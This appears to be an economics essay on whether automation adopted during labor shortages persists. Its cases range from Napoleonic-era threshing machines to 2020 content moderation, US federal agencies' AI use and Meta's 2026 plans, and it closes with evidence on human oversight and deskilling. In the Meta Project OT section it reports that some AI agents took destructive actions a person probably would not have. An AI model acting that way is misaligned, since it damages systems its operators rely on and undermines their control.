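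The shock also did not end completely, because tariffs on cotton goods followed the blockade. The tariffs can't easily explain why some French regions stayed ahead of others, but they may explain how the industry as a whole survived. Juhász notes that French cotton exports grew after the wars, even relative to British exports, which suggests that at least some firms had become competitive. The wider benefits eventually faded. In the published version, Juhász (2018) finds that regions with more spinning had higher industrial output per person up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

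The American Civil War (1861–65) provides a test of the claim about invention. In 1860 British mills got 77 percent of their raw cotton from the United States and 17 percent from India. When the Union navy blockaded the South, the mills' output fell by as much as half, and they had to turn to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and prepare for spinning. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, compares patents for the three kinds of machines that mattered most for Indian cotton with patents for other spinning technology.

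Inventors patented simple improvements within a year and more advanced machines later. Patents for the three kinds of machines peaked three years into the war and stayed high for only one or two years after it ended. After the braceros left, patents for the affected crops stayed high for at least 15 years. The two industries differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that inventors respond to scarcity only while it lasts.

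Their inventions remained useful after the war. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 19 to 30 percent less when using Indian cotton in 1868 than in 1862. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at the start of the war, as expected when mills had to use much more of it. It then recovered and stayed at or above its pre-war level through 1874, although Indian cotton was still unusually plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful, but their relative prices stayed low. Inventors paid them little attention because Britain imported so little of either.

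Hanlon tests a theory in which new technology can make an input more expensive as it becomes more plentiful, but only if the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is above 2. Estimates for Indian and American cotton range from 1.96 to more than 5.5, and the higher ones are imprecise. The price evidence is also a poor test of lock-in, because the relative supply of the two cottons had not returned to its old level.

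In Spain, invention lasted longer. *Imperial Threads* examines cotton patents after reforms in 1882 and 1891 gave Spanish manufacturers a captive market in the colonies. At the peak, cotton had 13.5 more patents per category than would be expected from other fibers. Much of the response came after 1898, when Spain lost its colonies. The study attributes this to inventors building on each other's knowledge. Spanish inventors may have continued because they had about 16 years to build up that knowledge, compared with four years of war in the British case.

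### Better options that people had overlooked

A shock can also have lasting effects by making people try something they should already have been doing. In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of the 270 London Underground stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) tracked commuters through their electronic fare cards. They selected people who traveled in the morning rush hour on all 18 non-strike working days in the data, and checked whether those who had to find a new route went back to the old one.

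Most commuters went back to their old route after the strike, but around one in 20 kept the new one, according to the researchers' summary, *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015). Larcom and colleagues conclude that these commuters had found a better route. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map is more distorted, which fits this explanation. The map shows how lines connect but is a poor guide to distance. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are only 260 meters apart, and many people take the train between them. Sunk cost can't explain the change, because commuters who tried another route had made no investment that they would lose by switching back. Two days are also too short to form much of a habit.

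The data end six working days after the strike, which is too early to tell whether commuters kept their new routes for months. But they show that people can overlook a better option even when they face the same choice every day. Economists have long argued about whether firms also overlook better options. Michael Porter suggested in 1991 that strict environmental rules can help companies by making them look for improvements. Skeptics reply that profit-seeking companies should have found those improvements on their own.

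Landowners who lost workers don't seem to have made such a discovery, since land values did not rise after the Mississippi flood and fell after the braceros left. This explanation is more plausible for cheap software that a manager has never tried. If a firm starts using an AI assistant when its bookkeeper quits and keeps it after hiring a replacement, the firm may simply have learned that the assistant is useful.

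Remote work probably lasted after 2020 through both discovery and coordination. Lockdowns made offices use video meetings and shared documents that had been available for years, and many people kept working from home for part of the week after the lockdowns ended. Some employers and employees had learned that it suited them. But an employee may also stay at home because colleagues do and the office would be empty, so a group of people could all prefer the office and still not go back. Remote work changes where people do a job without automating it, so it shows how a shock can change habits but isn't evidence about automation itself.

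### When the old arrangement comes back

Some very large shocks leave little trace. Allied bombing in the Second World War destroyed much of many Japanese cities and spared others, but Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, found that most cities regained their relative position within about 15 years. If a city's size depended mainly on the advantages of already being large, the damaged cities might have fallen behind permanently, much as the packing houses in the invented valley switched to machines for good once enough of them had done so. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list similar recoveries in Germany after the same war and in Vietnam.

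Davis and Weinstein think the cities recovered because they were in good places, with harbors, rivers or plains that bombs don't remove. The same parts of Japan have been crowded for centuries, with a correlation of 0.76 between regional population density in 1600 and in 1998. The advantages of being large may explain why the five largest regions' share of the population rose from 25 percent in 1920 to 41 percent in 1998. Those advantages seem to have made the existing centers bigger, and a temporary shock was not enough to move them.

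The finding suggests that increasing returns do not always make the effects of a large shock permanent. Its relevance to automation is limited, because bombing destroyed what was there without introducing a new technology for people to learn and keep. By analogy, we would expect employers to go back to workers after a shortage if the reasons for employing them remain. But one of those reasons is that workers are already trained, and a trained workforce, unlike a harbor, may not survive years of disuse.

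### Threshing machines after the Napoleonic Wars

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, took up about half of all labor on English farms between November and March. Workers did it by hand with flails until Andrew Meikle invented a practical machine in the 1780s. Powered by horses, the machine made each worker about five times as productive. By 1815 it was standard on most large grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland, according to Collins's *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*.

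War helped it spread to the south. At the peak in 1813, Britain's army and navy had more than 350,000 men, and wartime service took 10 to 14 percent of the adult male labor force. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) uses newspapers to track ten farm technologies in more than 10,000 parishes between 1790 and 1830. Naval captains had to find their own crews, often by force, and large warships could anchor only in certain places. Among coastal parishes, those closer to such an anchorage lost more men and adopted more labor-saving machines. They did not adopt more machines that created work, such as turnip cutters for preparing animal feed, so the effect was not just general enthusiasm for new equipment.

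The shortage then ended. By 1821 the army and navy were down to about 124,000 men, and the population was growing fast. Many farmers kept using threshing machines anyway, which suggests that scarce labor was not their only reason for using them, or that going back to the flail was not easy. In 1832 a respondent from Burnham, in Buckinghamshire, told a government inquiry that a machine could do in two months the threshing that took men ten months, and that farmers had hired fewer people as soon as they had one.

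It is unclear whether these farmers were locked in. They may have kept some machines only because they had already paid for them. But threshing machines had become cheaper and more reliable after 1810, and some farmers bought them after the war. The machines also got more grain out of the same crop, ten percent more by one contemporary estimate, so farmers might have chosen them even if workers were plentiful.

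Laborers had fewer alternatives because threshing had provided up to half of their winter income. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent, and more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on authorities followed across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Caprettini and Voth (2020) find in *Rage against the Machines* that 26.1 percent of parishes with threshing machines had riots, compared with 13.6 percent of parishes without them.

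Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, so Caprettini and Voth use soil as an instrument. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, although they had been no more peaceful before 1830. With this instrument, they estimate that each additional machine led to more than six additional riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple regression. The larger figure is implausible if taken literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. It is probably so large because the sources record few of the machines that existed. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them, so each recorded machine may represent several unrecorded ones.

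A poor harvest also contributed to the riots, as did landowners' takeover of common land where laborers used to keep animals. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, probably because workers near a town could look for other jobs. Caprettini and Voth report that winter unemployment in 1834 was 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. These figures are probably increases over the summer rate, since average winter unemployment in their data was 12.8 percent.

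After the riots, many farmers stopped using their machines, some of them on their landlords' orders. This is unusually clear evidence that employers can abandon automation even after paying for it. The threshing machine was among the most expensive farm equipment of the century, but the men who had threshed by hand still lived in the parish and needed work. Collins explains that farmers also had a financial reason to employ them, because local taxes paid for poor relief and a farmer who dismissed a laborer might have to help support him anyway. A Northamptonshire farmer in a parish with too little work said he used a machine only when his men preferred to do something else.

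The retreat did not last. Machines spread faster after 1835 as farms needed more labor, and faster still after 1850 as people left the countryside. Some farmers remained cautious into the 1860s. Many at first threshed only wheat by machine and kept the flail for other grain, to avoid putting too many people out of work at once. By the 1880s, machines threshed nearly all the grain in Britain. The war probably led farmers in the south to buy machines earlier, but ordinary economic pressure completed the change.

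The war may have had a more lasting effect on invention. The Royal Agricultural Society of England, founded in 1838, held competitions for new farm machines. Voth and colleagues find that, more than 20 years after the war ended, areas where the armed forces had recruited heavily had more competitors. Machines also performed better where more competitors entered. Wartime shortages had the largest effects in places with many blacksmiths, watchmakers and millwrights, who could build and improve the machines. As in northern France, the experience people gained during the shock seems to have had a longer-lasting effect than the equipment they bought.

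### What made the changes last

The table sorts the cases by the most likely reason that a change lasted or didn't.

| Change | After the shock | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning in northern France | lasted for more than 70 years | learning, perhaps also being near other firms |
| Inventions for Indian cotton | new patents fell after one or two years, better machines remained | learning, perhaps also sunk cost |
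| Cotton patents in Spain | continued after the loss of the colonies | learning |
| Routes to work in London | about one in 20 commuters kept the new one | discovery of a better option |
| Remote work | partly lasted | discovery and coordination |
| Sizes of Japanese cities | mostly back to normal within 15 years | old advantages survived |
| Threshing machines in southern England | lasted until 1830, then a partial retreat before they spread again | sunk cost or merit at first, later demand for labor |

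Sunk cost is the simplest explanation for lock-in, but none of these cases clearly depends on it. It may have mattered in Britain's cotton industry, where mills spent heavily on re-equipping to use Indian cotton. But it can't explain changes that outlast the equipment. Owners may also give up a machine before it wears out if keeping it brings other losses, such as a burned barn, as happened with threshing machines.

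A change that lasts because people discovered a better option is not a harmful trap. The London commuters could return to their old routes at any time and had no reason to. Changes that last through learning are harder to judge, because practice made French spinners more productive, but practice with one technology can also keep people from developing an alternative that would have been just as good. The risk of a trap is clearest when a change lasts through coordination, because people may be unable to go back alone even if they would all be better off going back together.

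Looking at newcomers is one way to tell these explanations apart. A packing house that opens after the border closure ends has no old machine to write off and no former staff to replace. If it hires packers while the older houses keep their machines, sunk costs or lost staff probably explain the difference. If it buys a machine too, the machine may simply be better, or it may be cheaper to use because mechanics and spare parts are now nearby.

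Newcomers would also need trained workers to hire. English farmers could return to the flail in 1830 because workers still knew how to use it. None of these studies follows an employer that wanted to go back to workers but found nobody who could still do the job.

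## Case reports: AI brought in when staff were missing

Surveys can count the firms that use AI, but they rarely measure how many mistakes the software makes or whether a firm later returns the work to people. Some large organizations publish figures on both. The most useful figures date from the spring of 2020, when YouTube and Facebook suddenly lost many of the people who check posts and videos, then got some back within months.

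### YouTube in 2020

YouTube uses machine learning to find videos that may break its rules and sends them to human reviewers. The reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic kept reviewers at home from March 2020, the company let the software remove videos without human review, rather than remove only as many as the remaining reviewers could check. It knew that many harmless videos would be removed too.

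YouTube could make this change very quickly because it already had the software and only had to let it act without a person's approval.

The table shows what happened to removals and appeals.

| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jan–Mar 2021 | Jul–Sep 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.6 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 | | about 271,000 |
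| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 160,000 | | about 29,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | | 11% |

The sources differ on the number of removals in the first quarter. Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. The lower figure fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. The 2020 appeal numbers come from MyJoyOnline, and the figure of 160,000 reinstatements comes from Search Engine Journal.

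Creators appealed about 3 percent of removals in each of the first two quarters of 2020, but they won twice as often in the second. YouTube reinstated about 7 of every 1,000 videos it removed before the change (using the lower figure for the first quarter) and about 14 of every 1,000 after it. The true error rate was probably much higher, because most creators never appeal. They also had less reason to appeal after the change, since YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a creator's account) for videos that no person had reviewed. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

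YouTube began to reverse the change within six months. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI*, a blog post from September 2020, quotes a *Financial Times* report that the company had gone back to using more human moderators because the machines were removing too much. The pandemic had taken some of its 10,000 moderators offline, but they were still available, so YouTube could bring them back without much recruiting or training. In the worked example, the firm drops its AI software soonest in this situation.

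How far human review came back is harder to tell, because the published figures don't include the share of decisions that people made. Removals were still at 9.6 million in early 2021, according to YouTube's *Managing content responsibly*. By the third quarter of 2022 they had fallen to 5.6 million, and Google's (2022) appeal figures for that quarter imply that 11 percent of appeals succeeded, less than half the rate before the pandemic. More human checking could explain the improvement, but so could better software or changes in YouTube's rules or in the videos people uploaded.

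### Facebook in 2020

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020 and relied more on software, but the effects differed by type of content. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, reports in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) that Facebook took action on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first. The software found 95 percent of it before any user complained, up from 89 percent.

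Facebook acted on 1.7 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the first quarter of 2020 but only 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020). Facebook explained in its *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that it relied heavily on people for this work, and that they couldn't do it at home because the material was so graphic. However, Gizmodo also gives a figure of 5 million for the last quarter of 2019, so most of the fall came in the first quarter of 2020, and reviewers went home only in the last month of that quarter. Something else must have contributed.

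By August, many reviewers were working from home and a smaller number had returned to offices. Action on sensitive content then recovered. Instagram, which Facebook owns, acted on 1.3 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the third quarter, up from 277,400 in the second. Its action on child nudity and sexual exploitation roughly doubled to 1.0 million pieces. Rosen (2020) reports in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that review capacity was still below normal.

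The amount of hate speech Facebook acted on stayed above its old level. It acted on 22.1 million pieces in the third quarter, almost as many as in the second, although more reviewers were available. The automation seems to have outlasted the shock, but the shock may not have caused it. Facebook attributes the rise to better detection in English and to extending its software to Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. It finished some of that work before the second quarter began.

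The figures also don't show whether the extra removals were correct. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals during these months, so it largely lacked the measure that exposed YouTube's mistakes. It also stopped estimating how often users saw violent content or adult nudity. A company that loses its reviewers can also lose its record of the software's errors, and a jump in removals may then look like progress.

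### The US tax agency after the cuts of 2025

Unlike companies that lost reviewers against their will during the pandemic, the US government created its own staff shortages in 2025 through buyouts, early retirements and dismissals. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had 28 percent fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, even after hiring about 2,000 people, according to its inspector general, TIGTA (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would make up for at least part of the loss (FedScoop, 2026).

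AI use at the IRS was growing long before that. The agency listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022, 107 in December 2024 and 126 in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by GAO, the investigative office of Congress. Voice bots and chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions handled about 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025. But most people file early in the year, when staff had only begun to leave, so the bots can't have been a response to the departures. The earlier growth followed a large increase in the agency's funding in 2022 and improvements in the technology.

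The cuts then removed many of the people who built and supervised the software. The research unit most involved in AI lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The technology chief's AI team lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. The AI governance team, which keeps the list of projects and helps their owners follow the rules, lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors. The purchasing office lost over 40 percent of its staff, and about 80 percent of the agency's AI projects depended to some degree on contractors.

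Auditors also found that automation can depend on the workers it was supposed to replace. One official said the IRS might not use a model for choosing which tax returns to audit, because there might be nobody to carry out the audits. Fewer audits also produce fewer results for training the next model. GAO warned that the agency could deploy AI without the staff to ensure it was used responsibly. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify the AI skills it lacked.

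To help get through the 2026 filing season, the IRS transferred almost 1,200 workers to the division that serves taxpayers, which more than 11,000 people had left, according to The Tax Adviser's *TIGTA* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the agency also rehired 422 people who had taken buyouts, because it couldn't do without them. A project to scan paper returns, meant to offset some of the staff losses, was already behind schedule in late 2025, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts* (2025). In July 2026, FedScoop (2026) reported that staff shortages and delays in processing technology had increased the backlog.

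The tax season still went better than many people expected. The national taxpayer advocate, an independent official inside the agency, called it "largely successful", though callers waited longer than usual to reach a person, according to NOTUS's *2026 Tax Season ‘Largely Successful’ Despite DOGE Cuts, Watchdog Finds* (2026). Some of the damage may take longer to appear, because a third of the agency's revenue agents, who audit complicated returns, had left, and missed audits don't delay refunds.

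### Social Security's telephone line

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, is a better example of software taking over work as staff left. The number of employees available to answer its national telephone line fell from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025. Software handled an average of almost 2.9 million calls a month in the year to September 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). Part of this increase may come from a change in counting method, because until April 2025 the agency counted the software's responses rather than the calls.

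The Social Security Administration's new telephone system includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. The agency began using the system in August 2024, before the staff cuts, so the cuts didn't cause the purchase, though they may have led managers to use the system more.

Waiting times fell, and people disagree about why. The average wait was 30 minutes in January 2025, 13.3 minutes in June and 7.5 minutes in July. In July SSA began taking about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to answer the national line. A critic quoted by Government Executive (2025) credited "the infusion of staff, not technology". The timing supports this explanation for the drop between June and July, but not for the larger drop before it, when the number of telephone staff was falling. Software may have caused some of that earlier drop, and so may the end of a surge in calls early in the year, after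 Congress changed the benefits of more than 3 million people.

The official average also understates how long callers wait, because it counts those who accept a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September 2025, those callers waited about an hour for the call. About 25 million calls that year ended without the caller getting any help.

No comparable figures show whether the chatbot's answers were right. SSA offers its survey only to callers who speak to an employee, and 87 percent of respondents said that SSA had resolved their problem on the first contact. SSA also reviews transcripts and collects comments on its website, but neither provides an error rate to compare with the employees'.

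Automation has continued to expand. In October 2026, SSA said that its average wait for the past fiscal year was 5.6 minutes and that automated routing and voice recognition handled 40 percent of calls (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). GovCIO Media's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* reports that another system had processed more than 340,000 claims for Medicare, the public health insurance program, from application to decision.

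These cases do not test lock-in, because the staff gap has not closed. Even the government's personnel office, OPM, was still struggling with staff losses in late 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026).

### Meta in 2026: automation without a shortage

Meta, Facebook's parent company, offers a comparison because it has since moved to automate the same kind of work without a shortage of reviewers. In March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content moderation "over the next few years" and that it would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It promised to deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

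The change seems to have been quick. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June and that the company expected the share to grow by the end of the year. But Facebook had used software to moderate content for years, so some of that half was not new.

In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the remaining moderators worked in "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said that the software misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Insiders also feared wide political consequences, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push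 risks sweeping political consequences* (2026).

Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the AI could make fewer mistakes on average and still make worse decisions in difficult cases or in smaller languages. The average improvement is also much smaller than the one Meta chose to highlight in its March announcement, in which the AI made over 60 percent fewer mistakes with one type of sexual content. Unlike YouTube, Meta has published no figures that would let outsiders compare successful appeals before and after the change.

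Meta was less successful in automating its own office and engineering work. Early in 2026 its managers drew up Project OT, a plan to have AI agents do much of the daily work and to shrink some teams by up to 60 percent. The plan included two rounds of layoffs, in May and November. The first cut about 10 percent of staff. Hours before it began, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg canceled preparations for the second, according to InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters investigation.

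Internal documents gave managers good reason for doubt. Changes to the company's code had risen by 220 percent in a year, but the number of new or updated features reaching users had risen by only 36 percent. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks had risen by 40 percent, and the time employees spent fixing them by 70 percent. Some agents had taken destructive actions that a person probably would not have taken.

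The software's failings only partly explain the retreat. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, emphasizes that the agents did less than managers had hoped, while *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) also describes an employee rebellion. Staff were especially angry about software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train the agents. These reports don't establish whether poor results alone would have stopped the plan.

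### Which deployments organizations reversed

| Deployment | Trained staff afterwards | Evidence of errors | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube removals, 2020 | still available | half of appeals succeeded | more human review within six months |
| Facebook, self-injury content, 2020 | returned gradually | fewer posts acted on | action recovered, at least on Instagram |
| Facebook, hate speech, 2020 | returned gradually | few appeals | software's larger role continued |
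| SSA telephone line, 2025 | fewer, with help from local offices | no comparable measure | automation expanded |
| Meta moderation, 2026 | cut, some teams disbanded | company tests and staff complaints | automation continuing |
| Meta's Project OT, 2026 | mostly still employed | more incidents and repairs | second round of layoffs canceled |

Organizations pulled back from AI when they still had people who could do the work. YouTube's reviewers were at home, and most of Meta's engineers still had their jobs when the company reversed course. That option can shrink quickly, as it did at the IRS. The agency got back 422 people, a little over 1 percent of the 31,000 who had left, and some of the AI specialists it had dismissed had already found other work.

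Whether automation lasts also seems to depend on who suffers from its mistakes. YouTube's creators could see that a video was gone and could complain formally. Meta's engineers had to repair the damage from faulty agents themselves. But someone who gets a wrong answer from a telephone chatbot may never find out, or may blame the rules instead. Software that makes such errors could stay in use for years without being any better than the people it replaced.

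Automation adopted in a crisis does not appear to be harder to reverse than automation adopted to save money. YouTube partly undid its emergency measure within months, while Meta's planned automation of moderation is still growing. One reason may be that everyone understood the 2020 arrangements as temporary. YouTube kept its reviewers because it expected to need them again, whereas a company that automates by choice has no expected date for going back. But Meta canceled the second half of Project OT, which it had also undertaken by choice, so the cause of a deployment can't be the whole explanation. Software is also far more capable in 2026 than it was in 2020, which could by itself explain why Meta has been slower to bring moderators back.

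Six deployments by three organizations are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a random sample. Journalists investigate failures at famous companies, and agencies announce their own successes. Neither kind of report will include a county office that lost two clerks and bought a program that processed its forms without trouble, or an office that quietly stopped using the program when it found new clerks. The known cases therefore can't show how often organizations go back to people. Even YouTube's reversal is known mainly because the company publishes its removals and appeals every quarter.

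Federal agencies could provide a fairer sample, because US law requires them to list their uses of AI every year. Researchers could compare agencies that lost many employees in 2025 with those that lost few, and include projects that nobody has written about. The lists would need correcting first. GAO found that the IRS had left out several tools used to build criminal cases, and that some projects were listed a year or two after they began. Dating projects by the year they were listed would make some older ones look like responses to the staff cuts.

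## Evidence on human oversight: can people still check and take over?

YouTube could undo its emergency automation in 2020 because its reviewers were still available. But reviewers also need the time, skill and authority to catch mistakes and stop the system. A shock can weaken oversight because new software increases the amount of work to check while experienced reviewers leave.

### Less time for each check

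Suppose ten reviewers in a government office each work eight hours a day and together check 1,000 benefit decisions, which gives them 4.8 minutes per decision. The office then brings in software that doubles its output to 2,000 decisions a day, and three reviewers leave. The other seven have about 1.7 minutes per decision.

| Minutes per decision | 1,000 decisions a day | 2,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
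| Ten reviewers | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Seven reviewers | 3.4 | 1.7 |

If the seven reviewers keep spending 4.8 minutes on each decision, they can check 700 a day, and the other 1,300 wait or go out unchecked. That may be acceptable if most decisions are simple and the reviewers can tell which ones are complex. But telling them apart takes experience, and an office that cuts staff through early retirement loses its most experienced people first.

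*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told developers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' main estimate, developers' own use of AI raised their output by 46 percent. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it could have had other causes.

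Developers at the company normally check each other's changes before they go into the product. The number of changes tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Software took over much of the checking.

| Share of code changes with | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89 | 68 |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 21 |
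| a review by AI | 19 | 84 |

Because the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, these shares imply that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but that the number no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature.

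These measures can miss many problems. Developers reverse a change only if someone notices it is faulty, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code, and even then they may repair it instead. The share of changes that are reversed can also fall while the number of reversals rises. At April 2026 usage levels, the average developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals as before, but 1.8 times as many changes. Neither measure captures hidden defects, outages, code that has become harder to maintain, or whether developers understand the code well enough to take over if the AI fails.

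Careful review didn't get faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes with a written human comment took at least 63 hours to complete. The figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review.

This company had no labor shortage and could add reviewers. An employer that doubled its output while losing staff would probably have had more trouble. Other developers report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 77.8 percent said their projects had more changes to review since AI-written changes became common.

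Human review remains common in some settings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 points lower, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few very productive people. Among "fleet operators", developers whose work shows heavy automation, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. These developers therefore already worked with less review than others before the decline.

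### Do people lose the skill?

Reviewers with enough time may still miss mistakes if they are out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. The clinics were in a trial in which the AI was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare how well doctors did without AI before and after they began working with it.

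They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The margin of error on this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the AI caused this fall, a clinic that switched its AI off after three months would find fewer growths than it did before adopting the software, even with the same doctors.

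However, the study has no comparison group of clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to examine people on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have hurried more, which could account for part of the apparent loss of skill, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took.

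The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changes the result, but patients can differ in other ways. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 percent, though that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without the AI, and so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

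The fall was also very uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, the latter a change within the margin of error. It fell most in the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found did not change.

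The study is a good reason to test doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI made them less skilled. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a study by Okumura and co-authors as a reassuring sign that doctors may instead learn from working with such software.

### Trusting the software too much

People can also keep their skills but not use them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians were worse at detecting breast cancer on X-rays when they expected help from software. In another, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. These early experiments did not measure what happened to patients. They suggest that a person and a program together may catch less than one would expect from testing each alone.

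The software company may have had the same problem. Throughout the study, the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Those reviewers may have read the changes carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read them at all. To find out, the company could add known errors to the review queue and count how many its reviewers catch.

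In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of the developers surveyed said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. But they may overstate how carefully they check, and the survey doesn't show how often they judge the comments correctly.

Training could help, but warning people about over-reliance may not be enough. Budzyń and colleagues suggest software that explains its advice, and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think a case through for themselves, for example by having them record their own judgment before they see the computer's. They propose both as subjects for medical research, not as proven remedies. Cognitive forcing also takes time, and a reviewer with 1.7 minutes per decision may not have enough.

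New reviewers are also hard to train quickly. He and colleagues cite research finding that the ability to evaluate and debug AI's work is concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap. If newcomers usually learn by doing routine work and the software now does that work, an employer may eventually run out of people who can check the software's output.

### When AI adds a check

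These worries rest on the assumption that a competent person would otherwise have checked the work, which may not be true during a shortage. A packing house that can't staff its night shift may have nobody looking for bad peaches, so even a mediocre camera would improve oversight. A telephone chatbot that is sometimes wrong may be better than having nobody answer the call.

AI can also catch things that careful people miss. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that this figure overstates the benefit, because the doctors in those trials may have become worse at working without AI. But the software could help many patients, since about a quarter of doctors fall short of the recommended detection rate.

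AI can also help reviewers understand what they are checking. In *Level Up!*, 79 percent of developers used AI to understand code changes or guide their review, and 25 percent used it to decide which parts deserved the most attention. Interviews suggested that developers may have started using AI for reviews because there were more changes to check, rather than AI reviews making the changes harder to manage.

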